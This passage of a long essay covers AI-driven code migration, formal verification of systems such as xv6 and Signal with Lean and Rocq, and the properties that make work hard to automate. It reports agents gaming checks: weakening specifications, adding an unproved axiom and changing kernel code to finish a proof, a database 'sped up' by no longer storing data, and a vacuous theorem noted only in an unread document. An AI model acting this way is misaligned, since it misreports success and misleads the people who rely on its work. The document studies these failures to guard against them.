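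Anthropic also relays a report from the payments company Stripe that Fable 5 compressed months of engineering into days in a codebase of 50 million lines. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) credits the new models with "otherwise-infeasible" migrations. Anthropic sells these models, and companies tend to publish the migrations that worked. Even so, Bun is in production, and its users can see whether it works.

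Larger and more complex programs still seem more expensive to hand over to AI, though not impossible. Bun cost about 16 cents a line ($165,000 for a million lines), while gotree cost under two cents a line. The comparison is rough because the two jobs used different models and Bun's price includes several rounds of review.

According to Anthropic, migrations also suit agents unusually well because the old code serves as the specification, thousands of files can be translated at the same time, and tests can show whether each piece is right. Sumner spent most of his own effort on the rules for translating from one language to the other. A trial on three files exposed two serious mistakes in those rules before agents applied them to all 1,448. Krieger ran the entire migration three times, improving the rules between runs, and kept only the third version. Repeating a migration this way works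 only when a full attempt costs little and does no harm.

Bun's tests were good, but they missed 19 faults, which the team has since fixed. That is a very good record for a million lines, but the faults surfaced only after the switch, in a finished program that had passed its tests.

FrontierCode 2.0 suggests that complexity is not a fixed limit on automation, since the best models lose less as the work grows. Its solutions touch 67% more files than those of the previous version, in codebases 25% larger, and the maintainers also mark more strictly. Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5% on the new version, while xAI's Grok 4.7 fell from 47.6% to 28.6%. Because Cognition changed the size of the tasks and the marking together, it is unclear how much each contributed to the drops.

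The Next Web's remedy is to divide a system into modules that each hide their workings behind a simple interface, an idea David Parnas published in 1972. An agent can then rewrite the inside of a module while an engineer checks only its behaviour at the boundary. Engineers can already give agents most of the work on a codebase with clear boundaries and thorough tests, and agents can help write missing tests. Tests for a production system would also have to cover rare collisions between requests, the habits of other teams and the state of half-finished jobs, which engineers usually learn about from outages.

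## Formal verification

Testing will probably miss a fault that affects one request in a million. A proof can rule it out, because a proof covers every input and every order of events within its assumptions. Until recently, proofs were too expensive for almost all software. Agents now do most of the proof writing, while people still do much of the work of deciding what to prove.

### Statement, proof and checker

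A theorem in Lean consists of a statement and a proof, and a small program checks that the proof establishes the statement. Lean treats the statement as a type, like "number" or "list" in a programming language, and the proof as a program that produces a value of that type. The checker confirms this much as a compiler confirms that a function meant to return a number returns one.

Lean's proof checker is separate from the parts that search for proofs and fill in routine steps. A bug in those parts can waste time but can't make an invalid proof pass, because the checker goes through the finished proof from the beginning. It checks proofs from AI models the same way.

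A valid proof of a worthless statement passes as well. This Lean code defines the sorting routine that always returns an empty list, and then proves that its output is in order:

```
def badSort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem badSort_sorted (xs : List Nat) :
    List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (badSort xs) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

In the theorem, the part before `:=` is the statement that every item in the output is no larger than any later item. The part after it is the proof, which uses a library fact that an empty list is always in order. Lean correctly accepts the proof, and only the missing condition, that the output be a permutation of the input, would rule the routine out.

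Conditions in between are still too weak:

| What the specification requires | A useless program that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | Return an empty list |
| It is in order and as long as the input | Return the right number of zeros |
| It is in order and contains the same values | Sort the list but drop repeats |
| It is in order and is a permutation of the input | None, since a list of numbers has only one ordered permutation |

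The third program would pass many casual tests, but given a list of payments, it would delete the entry for one of two customers who paid the same amount.

Experts make such mistakes too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives what looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more:

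`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

In Lean, `ℕ` includes zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a statement and would reject only an attempt to prove it.

### From twenty person-years to a hundred days

In 2009 a team in Australia finished proving that the C code of seL4, a microkernel, matches its formal specification, which rules out crashes and undefined behaviour. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that everything else on the machine depends on. The code was about 8,700 lines, and the proof, written in the proof assistant Isabelle, was about 200,000. The proof took about 20 person-years, roughly 11 on seL4 itself and the rest on tools and libraries. Designing and writing the kernel had taken about two person-years, and few projects could devote roughly nine times as much work to proof as to programming.

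In early 2026, AI still seemed some way from doing this work. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes giving Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 a single theorem from the seL4 proof. Both recognised the setting, but after about a minute of reasoning neither produced a valid proof, because they couldn't correctly use a command designed for this kind of proof.

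In October, Kaashoek and Zeldovich of MIT published a proof of the entire kernel of xv6, a small Unix-like system for teaching, in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026). Teams of Claude Code agents wrote the proofs in Rocq, a third proof assistant.

| | seL4, 2009 | xv6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Proof | 200,000 lines | 1.6 million lines |
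| Human effort | About 20 person-years | Two researchers over 102 days |
| What the proof takes on trust | The compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware | A model of the hardware, and Rocq |

Even if both researchers worked full-time for all 102 days, the xv6 proof took under seven person-months, about a thirty-fifth of the effort on seL4. It also covers several processors running at once and sudden power cuts, which the 2009 seL4 proof did not. But the researchers are experts, and they started from a logic for concurrent programs and an official model of the processor that the seL4 team didn't have.

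The xv6 proof has about 240 lines for each line of code, ten times the ratio for seL4, but nobody has to read them. Long, repetitive AI-written code makes ordinary software harder to change, whereas a proof is valid however long or ugly it is. Kaashoek and Zeldovich worried about length only because long proofs take longer to check, and they had agents shorten the checking time.

Automation of proof writing advanced quickly because the checker gives exact feedback with very little computation. If a proof needs 100 smaller results, called lemmas, and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, the chance that all 100 are right without a checker is about one in 38,000. With a checker, the agent can immediately identify and retry failed attempts, so errors don't accumulate as they do in long tasks without checks. It needs about 111 attempts on average to prove all 100 lemmas.

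The lemmas can also go to different agents. An engineer can state all of them first, assume they hold, and confirm that the main theorem follows before anyone proves them. In the xv6 project, each function had its own files for its specification and proof, so dozens of agents could work at the same time without interfering with each other.

Automatic proof checking also lets models train without a person marking their answers. A contributor to the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), a record of its online forum, described how research groups had translated large numbers of problems into Lean and trained models on them by trial and error, much as AlphaZero learned Go by playing itself. Later models learned to write Lean directly, checking their steps as they went.

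### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

Models now produce new mathematics along with the formal proof. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced new results on ten open problems from an internal model. The computing to find them would have cost outside customers about $2,000. People used the same model to write the papers, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. Much larger results followed within four months:

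| Question | Machine-checked answer |
|---|---|
| Can the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow produce infinite speeds from a smooth start? | Yes, under a smooth outside force (OpenAI, September) |
| Does 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, need exponential time, as the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds? | No (OpenAI and Anthropic, October) |
| Does every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional, separable complex Hilbert space have a nontrivial closed invariant subspace? | No, because there is a counterexample (Anthropic, December) |

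Kakaes writes in *Transformation*, a Quanta Magazine newsletter on mathematics and AI, that 10,000 agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians produced the Navier–Stokes result. A referee could take months to check such an argument by hand. With a machine-checked proof, the referee only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the question.

OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts on 6 October included proofs with no formal version. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the batch covered 372 problems. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error did not. A proof assistant would have rejected the faulty step. The lack of withdrawals among the manuscripts with Lean code is weak evidence by itself that formal checking prevented errors, because a single sign error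 caused all three withdrawals. At a rate of one error in about 400 manuscripts, fewer than one would be expected in the 325 or so with Lean code, even without formal checking.

A paper's Lean code may not prove the paper's claim. Xena counts about 38 papers, out of 290 theorems with Lean code, whose code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the paper could easily assume it did.

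A Lean statement is easier to check when its terms are already defined in Mathlib, Lean's main library, because human experts review Mathlib. The invariant subspace problem takes a few lines to state because Mathlib already defines the operators and spaces involved. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines of new definitions. The company Axiom had AI prove the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The statement depended on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully.

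In Xena's view, the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that the system proved it. The theorem gives a complete list of the finite simple groups. If one of the definitions described the wrong group, the list would probably be incomplete, so the theorem would be false and the proof would fail. Proving a difficult theorem in mathematics is therefore a partial check on its definitions.

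### Why software is different

A mistake in a software specification often makes the proof easier, because a missing requirement leaves the program with less to satisfy. For example, if a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns the empty list satisfies it. An agent trying to finish a proof therefore tends to benefit from weakening the statement it has to prove.

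Kaashoek and Zeldovich saw agents change specifications to make proofs easier, sometimes until a specification required almost nothing. This happened early in the project, when each function's specification, proof and definitions shared one file. One agent couldn't prove a function correct because the function had a bug. It didn't notice the bug, and to get past the difficulty it changed the kernel's code and added an axiom, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof. Separating the files helped, and so did an automatic report of every axiom that the final theorem depends on.

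Other tools have similar loopholes. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) examines AI-written code that passes its checker but proves nothing useful. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a programmer can mark a lemma as an axiom or switch off verification for part of a program. These features have legitimate uses while a project is unfinished, but they also let an agent report success without a proof.

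Benchmarks from 2025 tested the parts of verified programming separately. *VERINA* gave models descriptions of small programs and scored the code, specification and proof they wrote in Lean, each on its own. *CLEVER*, also in Lean, had 161 problems. For each one, a model had to write a specification and prove it equivalent to a hidden one written by people, then write a program and prove that it met the specification. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, people supplied the formal specification and the model wrote the program and proof in Lean, Dafny or Verus, which verifies Rust programs.

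| Task | Benchmark | Best result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Write the specification | *VERINA* | About half |
| Write the proof, in one attempt | *VERINA* | Under 5% |
| Write the program and proof from a specification | *A benchmark for vericoding* | 82.2% in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus, 26.8% in Lean |
| Do everything from a description | *CLEVER* | One problem of 161 |

In 2025, models were much better at writing specifications than proofs. Their results differed between languages mostly because they got different amounts of help. Dafny's verifier finds many proof steps automatically and works with ideal mathematical numbers, while Verus also has to handle machine numbers, which overflow when they get too large. The Lean models had learned mostly from mathematics, and during the test they could see the state of their proof only five times per problem, whereas a person writing Lean sees it constantly.

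These scores are out of date, and the tasks were very small. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) notes that the programs in some common Dafny benchmarks average 19 lines. A more recent test uses harder problems from research-level theoretical computer science. *Turing Agent* (Hu, 2026) reports that a system built on two open-weight models produced a faithful formal version in 57–62% of cases. The same system formalised three results from OpenAI's October release that had no complete formal proof, and one of them needed about a hundred lemmas.

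### Large proofs and what they cover

The biggest verification projects of 2026 are thousands of times larger than the benchmark tasks. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem on open-source libraries that Google's OSS-Fuzz service already fuzzes, meaning it runs them on huge numbers of generated inputs and looks for crashes. Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). In November, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind's agents had written over three million lines of Lean to verify the core protections of the messaging app Signal. Ten agents also built and verified lean-zip, a version of the widely used zlib compression software.

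| Project | What the proof establishes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 123 OSS-Fuzz libraries | 239 entry points exit normally on any input under 64 MB | Whether the output is right, and other ways into the libraries |
| Signal | Core cryptographic protections hold down to the machine instructions | The rest of the app |
| lean-zip | Decompressing a compressed file under 1 GB returns the original | The archive reader, and the software that runs Lean programs |
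| xv6 | The system stays safe, and typed commands produce only permitted output | Whether it ever responds, and leaks between processes |

The OSS-Fuzz project needed very little new specification. People had already written the fuzz tests, each of which runs a library in a particular way, and Anthropic turned "this test found no crash" into "no input under 64 MB can cause a crash". The proofs cover far more inputs than testing could. There are over a trillion possible five-byte files, and 100 million test runs would cover less than a hundredth of one percent of them. But the property is weak. A library that returned nothing for every input would satisfy it, just as the empty list satisfies the careless sorting specification. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the work took a few weeks and modelled each program as running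 in a single thread. The proofs therefore don't cover collisions between simultaneous requests.

On its own, the lean-zip theorem has the same weakness. A compressor and decompressor that both left every file unchanged would satisfy it, because they would always return the original. Ruling that out requires a separate statement about the compressed format, and lean-zip's proofs do cover the steps of that format.

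A careful attempt to break lean-zip supports the proof. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes how Claude attacked the program over a weekend. The theorems and documentation were removed first so that Claude wouldn't know the code had been verified. More than 105 million runs found no memory faults in the verified code, but they found two faults outside it. The unverified archive reader relied on the size stated in a 156-byte file, which claimed to contain several exabytes, and crashed trying to reserve the memory. The other fault was in Lean's own runtime and so affected every compiled Lean program.

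### What people still have to trust

Both lean-zip faults were in parts of the system that the proof did not cover. Every verified system has such parts, and much of the remaining expert work is deciding what the proof should cover and checking the rest.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved that if a user types `echo hello world`, the only output xv6 can produce is `hello world` or one of a few listed errors. A kernel that never printed anything would also satisfy that theorem. They ruled this out by running the system and looking at the screen, a quick test that covers what the proof misses. They also found that their theorem about recovering from power cuts was, for a time, empty, because it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so nothing could go wrong on it. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that neither researcher had read to the end,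 and mentioned it only when they asked whether the work was finished.

A proof about machine code relies on a mathematical model of the machine, and that model may be wrong. The official RISC-V model used in the xv6 proof had a bug that let one processor core accidentally bring back a piece of memory that another core had removed from use. The researchers found the bug when they couldn't complete a proof that should have worked. They also compared their model's behaviour with an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated chip, which can expose differences but can't show that none remain. Verifying software that depends on card companies, network connections and other teams' services would require models of those as well, and nobody publishes official ones.

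The proof checker Lean had a soundness bug in 2026, a fault that can let a false statement pass, and according to Xena, there may be others. A second, independent checker makes an undetected error much less likely, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich have since moved their whole proof from Rocq to Lean. Large proofs are also hard to check. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Xena's author ran out of memory trying to check it, then succeeded on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory that Anthropic lent him. A result is less trustworthy when only a few people have the computing resources to recheck it.

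Any edit to xv6 changes the compiled program, so addresses move and proofs across the project break. Few people would be willing to repair them after every change. Agents did it within several hours each time and wrote tools to make the next repair easier. *PROMISE* (2026), which tests proof generation on 223 theorems from the seL4 project, counts a proof as valid only if the entire surrounding theory still builds. Changing a specification is slower than changing code, since every proof that relies on it may need to change too. In the xv6 project, each round of specification changes took about an hour, and the researchers often needed many rounds because each one revealed only one problem.

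The xv6 console theorem rests on about 4,600 lines of definitions and a processor model of about 21,000 lines, out of 1.6 million lines in total. People need to check only the definitions in the final theorem, because a mistake in the specification of a function inside the kernel usually prevents that theorem from following.

### Whether models can write the specification too

Agents did badly at the design work in the xv6 project. When asked to verify the file system, they wrote specifications about individual bytes on the disk. These became too long to use, and the researchers had to make the agents introduce the ideas of a file and a directory. The agents also had trouble deciding which part of the program should control shared data. On several large changes, they kept adding lemmas for days without getting closer to the goal, and three of those changes took three attempts each. The researchers'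 instructions were about three times as long as their paper, which is more than fifty pages long.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich partly blame themselves for these failures. They say that each time they hadn't fully understood the problem they were setting, and they learned what to ask for from the agent's failed attempt. People usually find specifications this way too, and agents have made it much less laborious, since a failed proof now takes some computing instead of a month of a colleague's time.

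The researchers' experience also suggests that better organisation can replace some of the human effort. One agent spent two days revising a flawed design for a very hard proof. The researchers then had two other agents review the design. After about ten rounds of review over a few hours, the first agent finished the proof in two more hours. The strongest models were good at keeping specifications meaningful, while cheaper ones could only fill in proofs. On the scale from AL0 to AL5, proving a function from a clear specification was already close to AL5 in this project, while the overall design was nearer AL3.

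Specifications don't always have to come from an expert. Fuzz tests supplied them for the OSS-Fuzz libraries, and a working program can supply them for its replacement. Models can also infer some rules that nobody wrote down. They have to form some idea of such rules to recognise logic bugs, which are places where a program breaks the implicit rules of how it should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using models to find these bugs and found that the simplest methods worked best.

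A checker can help test a specification. One agent can propose the specification, and another can look for the most useless program that satisfies it, such as one that returns an empty list. Two agents can write specifications separately and try to prove them equivalent, as in *CLEVER*. An agent can also try to prove that each input has only one correct output, which is true if the specification requires the same numbers in sorted order and false for the careless version. These checks would probably have caught the empty theorem about power cuts, because a system that never saved anything would have satisfied it.

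They work less well when nobody has written the requirement down. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by quietly stopping it from storing data. The change passed every test. Nobody had specified that a database must store data, because any engineer would have taken it for granted. A model that has learned what databases are for can add that requirement itself, and newer models should do so more often.

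Some requirements don't exist until somebody decides them. Suppose the online shop wants its payments sorted by date. Two payments on the same day can go in either order, so an attempt to prove that the specification allows only one output will fail. An agent could discover this in seconds and ask which order the shop wants. The finance team may need them in order of arrival, or it may not care, but there is no right answer until someone there decides.

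## What makes some work harder to automate

Agents proved an entire operating-system kernel correct in about a hundred days, but the two researchers directing them had to keep correcting the definition of correctness. At OpenAI, agents succeed at most training-run checks and fail at most serving-code tasks. Success varies too much within a single field for the subject matter to be the main cause. Six properties of the work are more likely causes: how easily anyone can check an answer, how long the check takes and what it costs, how much necessary information nobody has written down, how often a change in one place breaks something elsewhere, how rarely the worker may fail, and how far the hardest work exceeds what models can do now. Evidence supports all six, but each has exceptions.

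### Checkability

A Sudoku takes far longer to solve than to check, and people can tell whether a website works without being able to build one. In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei generalized from such cases in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He argued that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He called this the verifier's law, or verifier's rule.

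Some tasks lack this gap. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as long as adding them, and checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. Wei's extreme example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a second to propose but would take years to test.

Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to train on. Proving a lemma in Lean meets nearly all of them, while choosing a research question meets none.

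| Condition | Proving a lemma | Choosing a research question |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees which answers are good | The proof assistant settles it | Researchers can disagree for years |
| Checking one answer takes seconds | Usually | It takes months |
| Many checks can run at once | As many as there are processors | Each question needs its own project |
| The check tracks quality closely | Almost perfectly | Bad luck or poor execution can sink a good question |
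| Answers can be ranked from better to worse | A proof only passes or fails, but pass rates over many lemmas can be ranked | Only by opinion |

Guessing a random 20-character password shows why the last condition matters. The task meets the other four, because a computer can check millions of guesses a second without error. But a wrong guess gives no hint of how close it was, so practice doesn't help. By contrast, a model that proves 31% of lemmas is measurably better than one that proves 30%, and training can build on the difference.

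People can also make a task checkable by preparing the checks in advance. Once someone writes an answer key for a set of maths problems, or thorough tests for a program, a lab can use them to score millions of attempts. Uncheckable work is therefore hard to automate partly because nobody has yet paid for this preparation.

The clearest evidence for the rule comes from scoring the same work in two ways. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, and its code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of the results by hand and found none that a maintainer could accept as is. Four of the 15 had passed the maintainers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that code like this needed another 26 minutes of human work, on tasks that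 took the original maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The model is nearly two years old and four is a tiny sample, but newer agents still lose marks for such faults on FrontierCode 2.0.

Ordinary office work doesn't fit the rule well. No program can reliably score a business letter, yet managers could have used about 60% of the answers in Mertens and colleagues' tests without edits. Models learned much of that skill by predicting human writing, where the text itself supplies the correct answer. The rule applies mainly to what reinforcement learning can add.

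People also disagree about how much of the world can be checked. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* argues that anyone who researches an everyday product in depth will usually find it worse than it could have been, in ways they would never have noticed otherwise. Companies have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't see. According to the essay, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks such cases are exceptions. If the essay is right, the checks for many apparently checkable tasks miss much of what matters, and training would improve only what the checks cover.

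### Slow and costly feedback

An exact check is of little use for training if it takes three months. If a program's tests run in ten seconds, one machine can test 8,640 versions a day. A company that changes its subscription page to see whether fewer customers leave within 90 days gets only four results a year from each group of customers, and more computers won't speed this up. Wei thinks fast iteration is why progress has been so much quicker in the digital world than in the physical one.

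Long tasks have a related problem even when every step is quick. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that work over many steps, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) found that a single pass or fail at the end becomes less informative as tasks get longer. If an agent takes 200 steps and the result is wrong, the training signal counts against all 200, even if only one was a mistake. Researchers respond by scoring intermediate steps, which requires someone to define progress. Chen and colleagues warn that training and evaluation may then share assumptions about progress, so a mistaken assumption would raise scores in both without improving the work.

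Simulation can sometimes replace slow feedback. Robots can practise walking far more often in a simulator than on real ground. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a position paper from Grid Robotics, credits this training with agile movement in robots, though the resulting controllers work only for particular tasks and bodies. Old records also help, and the logs of past training runs may be partly why agents monitor new runs so well.

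### Information nobody has written down

Missing information limits any agent, however capable. If a request leaves three choices open and the agent guesses what the person wanted with 80% accuracy each time, it gets all three right only 51% of the time. To do much better, it has to ask or find a record of the answer.

METR's first paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, reported much lower performance on less structured, "messier" tasks. A more recent example is updating old scientific software. Small academic teams often wrote it to support a single paper, without time for proper tests, and whole fields now depend on it. According to The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software*, a field report by OpenAI and academic partners found that agents can update these programs and make them faster, but that much of the work then shifts from writing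 code to verifying results. An agent can check that the new version gives the same answers as the old one, but it may need a specialist to tell it whether those answers were scientifically right, because the code doesn't record that.

METR's 18 open-source tasks are a counterexample to this explanation. All discussion of the two projects was public, and METR judged that none of the tasks needed private knowledge. The agent could read the existing code and documentation, but its work still fell short of the projects' standards. At least in early 2025, agents made poor use of context they already had.

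A company can also remove much of this obstacle by recording more. An agent with access to every message, meeting transcript and incident report could know more about a system than any one employee, though these records would not cover decisions that nobody has made yet.

### Coupling

In tightly coupled systems, a change in one part tends to break others. Suppose each repair breaks `r` other things on average, and each of those needs a repair of its own. The total number of repairs that follow from one change is

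`1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)`

as long as `r` is below 1. If `r` is 0.5, each change leads to two repairs, and if it is 0.9, to ten. At 1 or above, the expected number has no limit. An agent may therefore cope well with a tidy codebase and never finish on one that is only somewhat more tangled. A better agent foresees more of the breakage, which lowers `r`, so a modest gain in skill can suddenly make a hard codebase manageable.

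Agents can create the same kind of cascade within their own work. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the error typically entered 18% of the way through, and the symptom appeared after about another two-thirds of the run, during which agents could build on a wrong belief. Outside services add to the problem. Conventional software can attach a key to each payment request so a repeated request counts only once. An agent rewrites its request when it retries, so the wording or format may differ, and the service may treat the retry as a new payment.

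Coupling alone did not stop agents in the xv6 proof. Any edit to the kernel broke proofs across the project, but agents repaired them within hours because the proof assistant listed every proof that had failed. Coupling is much more dangerous when the breakage is silent, as in the online shop, where stopping one team's job could have erased another team's ledger entries.

### Required reliability

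An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. At 99.9% per step the chance is 90%, and at 99.99% it is 99%. A long task that tolerates no mistakes therefore requires an error rate so low that few people could achieve it either.

Catching and undoing errors changes the result. Suppose the agent gets a step wrong with probability `ε`, and a check catches the error with probability `d`. If the check catches it, the agent undoes the step and tries again, with the same odds as before. The probability that an error survives the step is then

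`ε(1 − d) / (1 − εd)`

With an error rate of 1%, the chances are as follows.

| Errors the check catches | Chance that an error survives a step | Chance of 100 correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% |
| Half | About 0.5% | 60% |
| 90% | About 0.1% | 90% |
| 99% | About 0.01% | 99% |

A check that catches nine errors in ten is therefore worth about as much as a model that makes a tenth as many.

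All of this depends on the agent being able to undo a step. If the check catches 90% of errors but the agent can't reverse them, it still completes only 37% of runs correctly. In about 57% it stops at an error the check has caught and calls for help, and in about 6% it misses its first error and carries on. That is much safer than not checking, but a person still has to deal with more than half of the runs.

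Frequent checks also save work. If a perfect check runs only at the end of the 100 steps, the agent needs 273 steps on average to produce one correct run, because it has to start again after every failure. Checking every 25 steps cuts that average to 129, and checking every step cuts it to 101.

Real agents seem to make poor use of their chances to correct errors. Something flagged a problem in 31% of Wang and colleagues' failed runs, but the response never removed the error. This doesn't show how often agents recover in general, because a run in which an agent caught and fixed its mistake would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample. Chen and colleagues report that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it unless they can check it against something external, such as a test result. In the formula, `d` may be high when a proof assistant does the checking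 and low when the agent rereads its own work.

A partly reliable check is still useful if a better one is available but takes more resources to run. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* shows that the best policy sets two thresholds on the weaker check's score. It accepts answers above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and runs the better check on those in between. In experiments on mathematical reasoning and sequential decisions, this was about as reliable as running the better check every time.

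People make mistakes and still complete long tasks, so unreliability alone need not prevent automation. A typist who hits the wrong key once in a hundred characters has about two chances in a billion of typing a 2,000-character page without an error. With a backspace key, the same typist can finish any number of pages. The error rate a worker can have and still finish a task depends on how soon mistakes are noticed and how easily they can be reversed.

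### Headroom

Headroom is the number of doublings between the models' time horizon and a field's complexity ceiling. For a model with a 27-hour horizon, headroom is a little over five doublings if the field's hardest work takes one researcher six months, and less than one if it takes a week.

Where models were close to human experts, they have tended to overtake them quickly. Margondai and colleagues estimate that models usually go from well below expert level to matching or exceeding it in one to two years. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, experts scored 65% in late 2023 and the best model scored 39%. Models passed the experts within about a year. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's systems earned 28 of 42 points, but experts had to translate the problems into a formal language and the systems needed days of computing. A year later, another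 of its models earned 35 points, working in plain language within the contestants' time limit.

Headroom in hours is a bad measure when the time a task takes people is a poor guide to how difficult it is for models. Agents have settled mathematical questions that people had worked on for decades, yet they failed most of the much shorter office-style tasks in OSWORLD 2.0. A field with little headroom on average can also include a few tasks that models can't do, however short those tasks are.

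### The three fields compared

| | Machine-learning research | Systems and infrastructure engineering | Formal verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkability | Mixed. A program can score code and speed, but not whether a question was worth asking | Mixed. Tests cover written requirements, but often miss heavy load and lost data | Split. Checking a proof is exact, but no program can tell whether a specification says what people want |
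| Feedback | Fast on small models, but weeks and great expense at full scale | Minutes for tests, but days or longer for rare faults in live systems | Seconds to hours for a proof, but a specification's flaws may surface only in use |
| Unwritten information | Moderate. Experienced researchers remember what failed and why, though logs record much of it | High. Other teams' habits and workarounds are often in nobody's documents | Low for proofs, which need only what is in the files. High for what users expect |
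| Coupling | Moderate. Changes to a model interact, but each experiment is separate from the others | High and often silent, because services share databases, queues and customers | High but visible, because the checker reports every proof that an edit breaks |
| Required reliability | Low for small experiments, where a mistake wastes some computing. High for choosing a full-scale run | High, because a mistake can destroy data or charge customers twice | Low for proof attempts, which can fail harmlessly. High for the final specification |
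| Headroom | Large. Working out why a method fails at scale can take months | Large. Moving a live service to new storage takes a long time and involves several teams | Small for proofs, since agents have proved whole systems. Larger for designing the specification |

Adding up the hard cells in each column would be misleading, because the properties affect each other. An agent can be less reliable when its work can be checked exactly and with little effort, since failed attempts do little harm. Coupling is less dangerous when actions can be reversed. A single hard property can also be enough to keep people involved. For example, an agent with perfect judgment still couldn't repair the shop's failed payments without the card company's records.

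Formal verification has the sharpest contrasts between tasks. Searching for a proof is easy to automate by almost every measure, and agents have taken over most of it. Writing the specification, often done by the same person, is harder to automate because a bad specification can pass every check the proof assistant makes. In systems engineering, the hard parts tend to depend on information and permission as much as skill, so a more capable model wouldn't remove all of them. In machine-learning research, the difficulty is mostly in choosing which questions to study and which large runs to do.

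### Robots and Moravec's paradox

Robotics is a useful test because it is so different from the three fields. According to the 2026 AI Index, which Margondai and colleagues cite, robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks. Most chores take people minutes, so robots' time horizon was presumably far shorter than the hours-long horizon of software agents.

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could play draughts or do well on intelligence tests with relatively little trouble, but struggled to see and move as well as a one-year-old. The idea that what is easy for people can be hard for machines, and the reverse, is called Moravec's paradox. Moravec attributed it to evolution. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so people do these things without effort and don't notice how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning evolved recently,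 and it feels hard because people are not very good at it.

The six properties account for much of the difficulty. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* illustrates them with a robot that has to bring someone a cup. The grasping software may report success while the cup is still on the shelf, so the robot needs a camera to check. A real arm that makes one attempt every 30 seconds makes 2,880 a day, and a faster computer doesn't speed it up. The person may prefer a particular cup but never have said so. Somebody may walk into the room halfway through. If the cup breaks, nobody can undo it. The robot also has to react faster than a large model can think, so the paper proposes a separate monitor that can stop the arm without waiting for the model.

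Moravec's paradox suggests that how hard a skill is to automate also depends on how much of it people have recorded, which the six leave out. Models can train on millions of pages of worked mathematics but on hardly anything about how tightly to hold a wet cup, because people learn that without words.

The account explains recent robotics results less well. Within weeks of the release of GPT-6 Astra, systems built on it and similar models matched or beat robot controllers trained for specific tasks on many benchmarks. In an early evaluation, they did so without any fine-tuning for the tasks. Slow feedback and irreversible mistakes should have held robotics back, but general ability learned elsewhere made up for much of this. The paper cautions that the results are hard to compare because the evaluations gave models different amounts of task knowledge and allowed different numbers of actions.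 Benchmarks are also more orderly than real settings such as kitchens.

### Lags or limits

The robot results are the kind of evidence behind a rival view, that gains in general capability improve performance in every field and some fields are only months behind others. On this view, proof writing was automated first because it was the easiest place to start, and research judgment and incident response will follow without a separate breakthrough. Margondai and colleagues cite METR's finding of broadly similar doubling rates across nine benchmark domains, as one would expect if the same improvement drove all of them.

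Forecasters have also tended to underestimate progress, though less consistently than it first appears. Cotra soon decided that a January forecast for the end of 2026 was much too low, but METR's November figure of 27 hours, on new and harder tasks, fell within the forecast's middle range of 15 to 40 hours.

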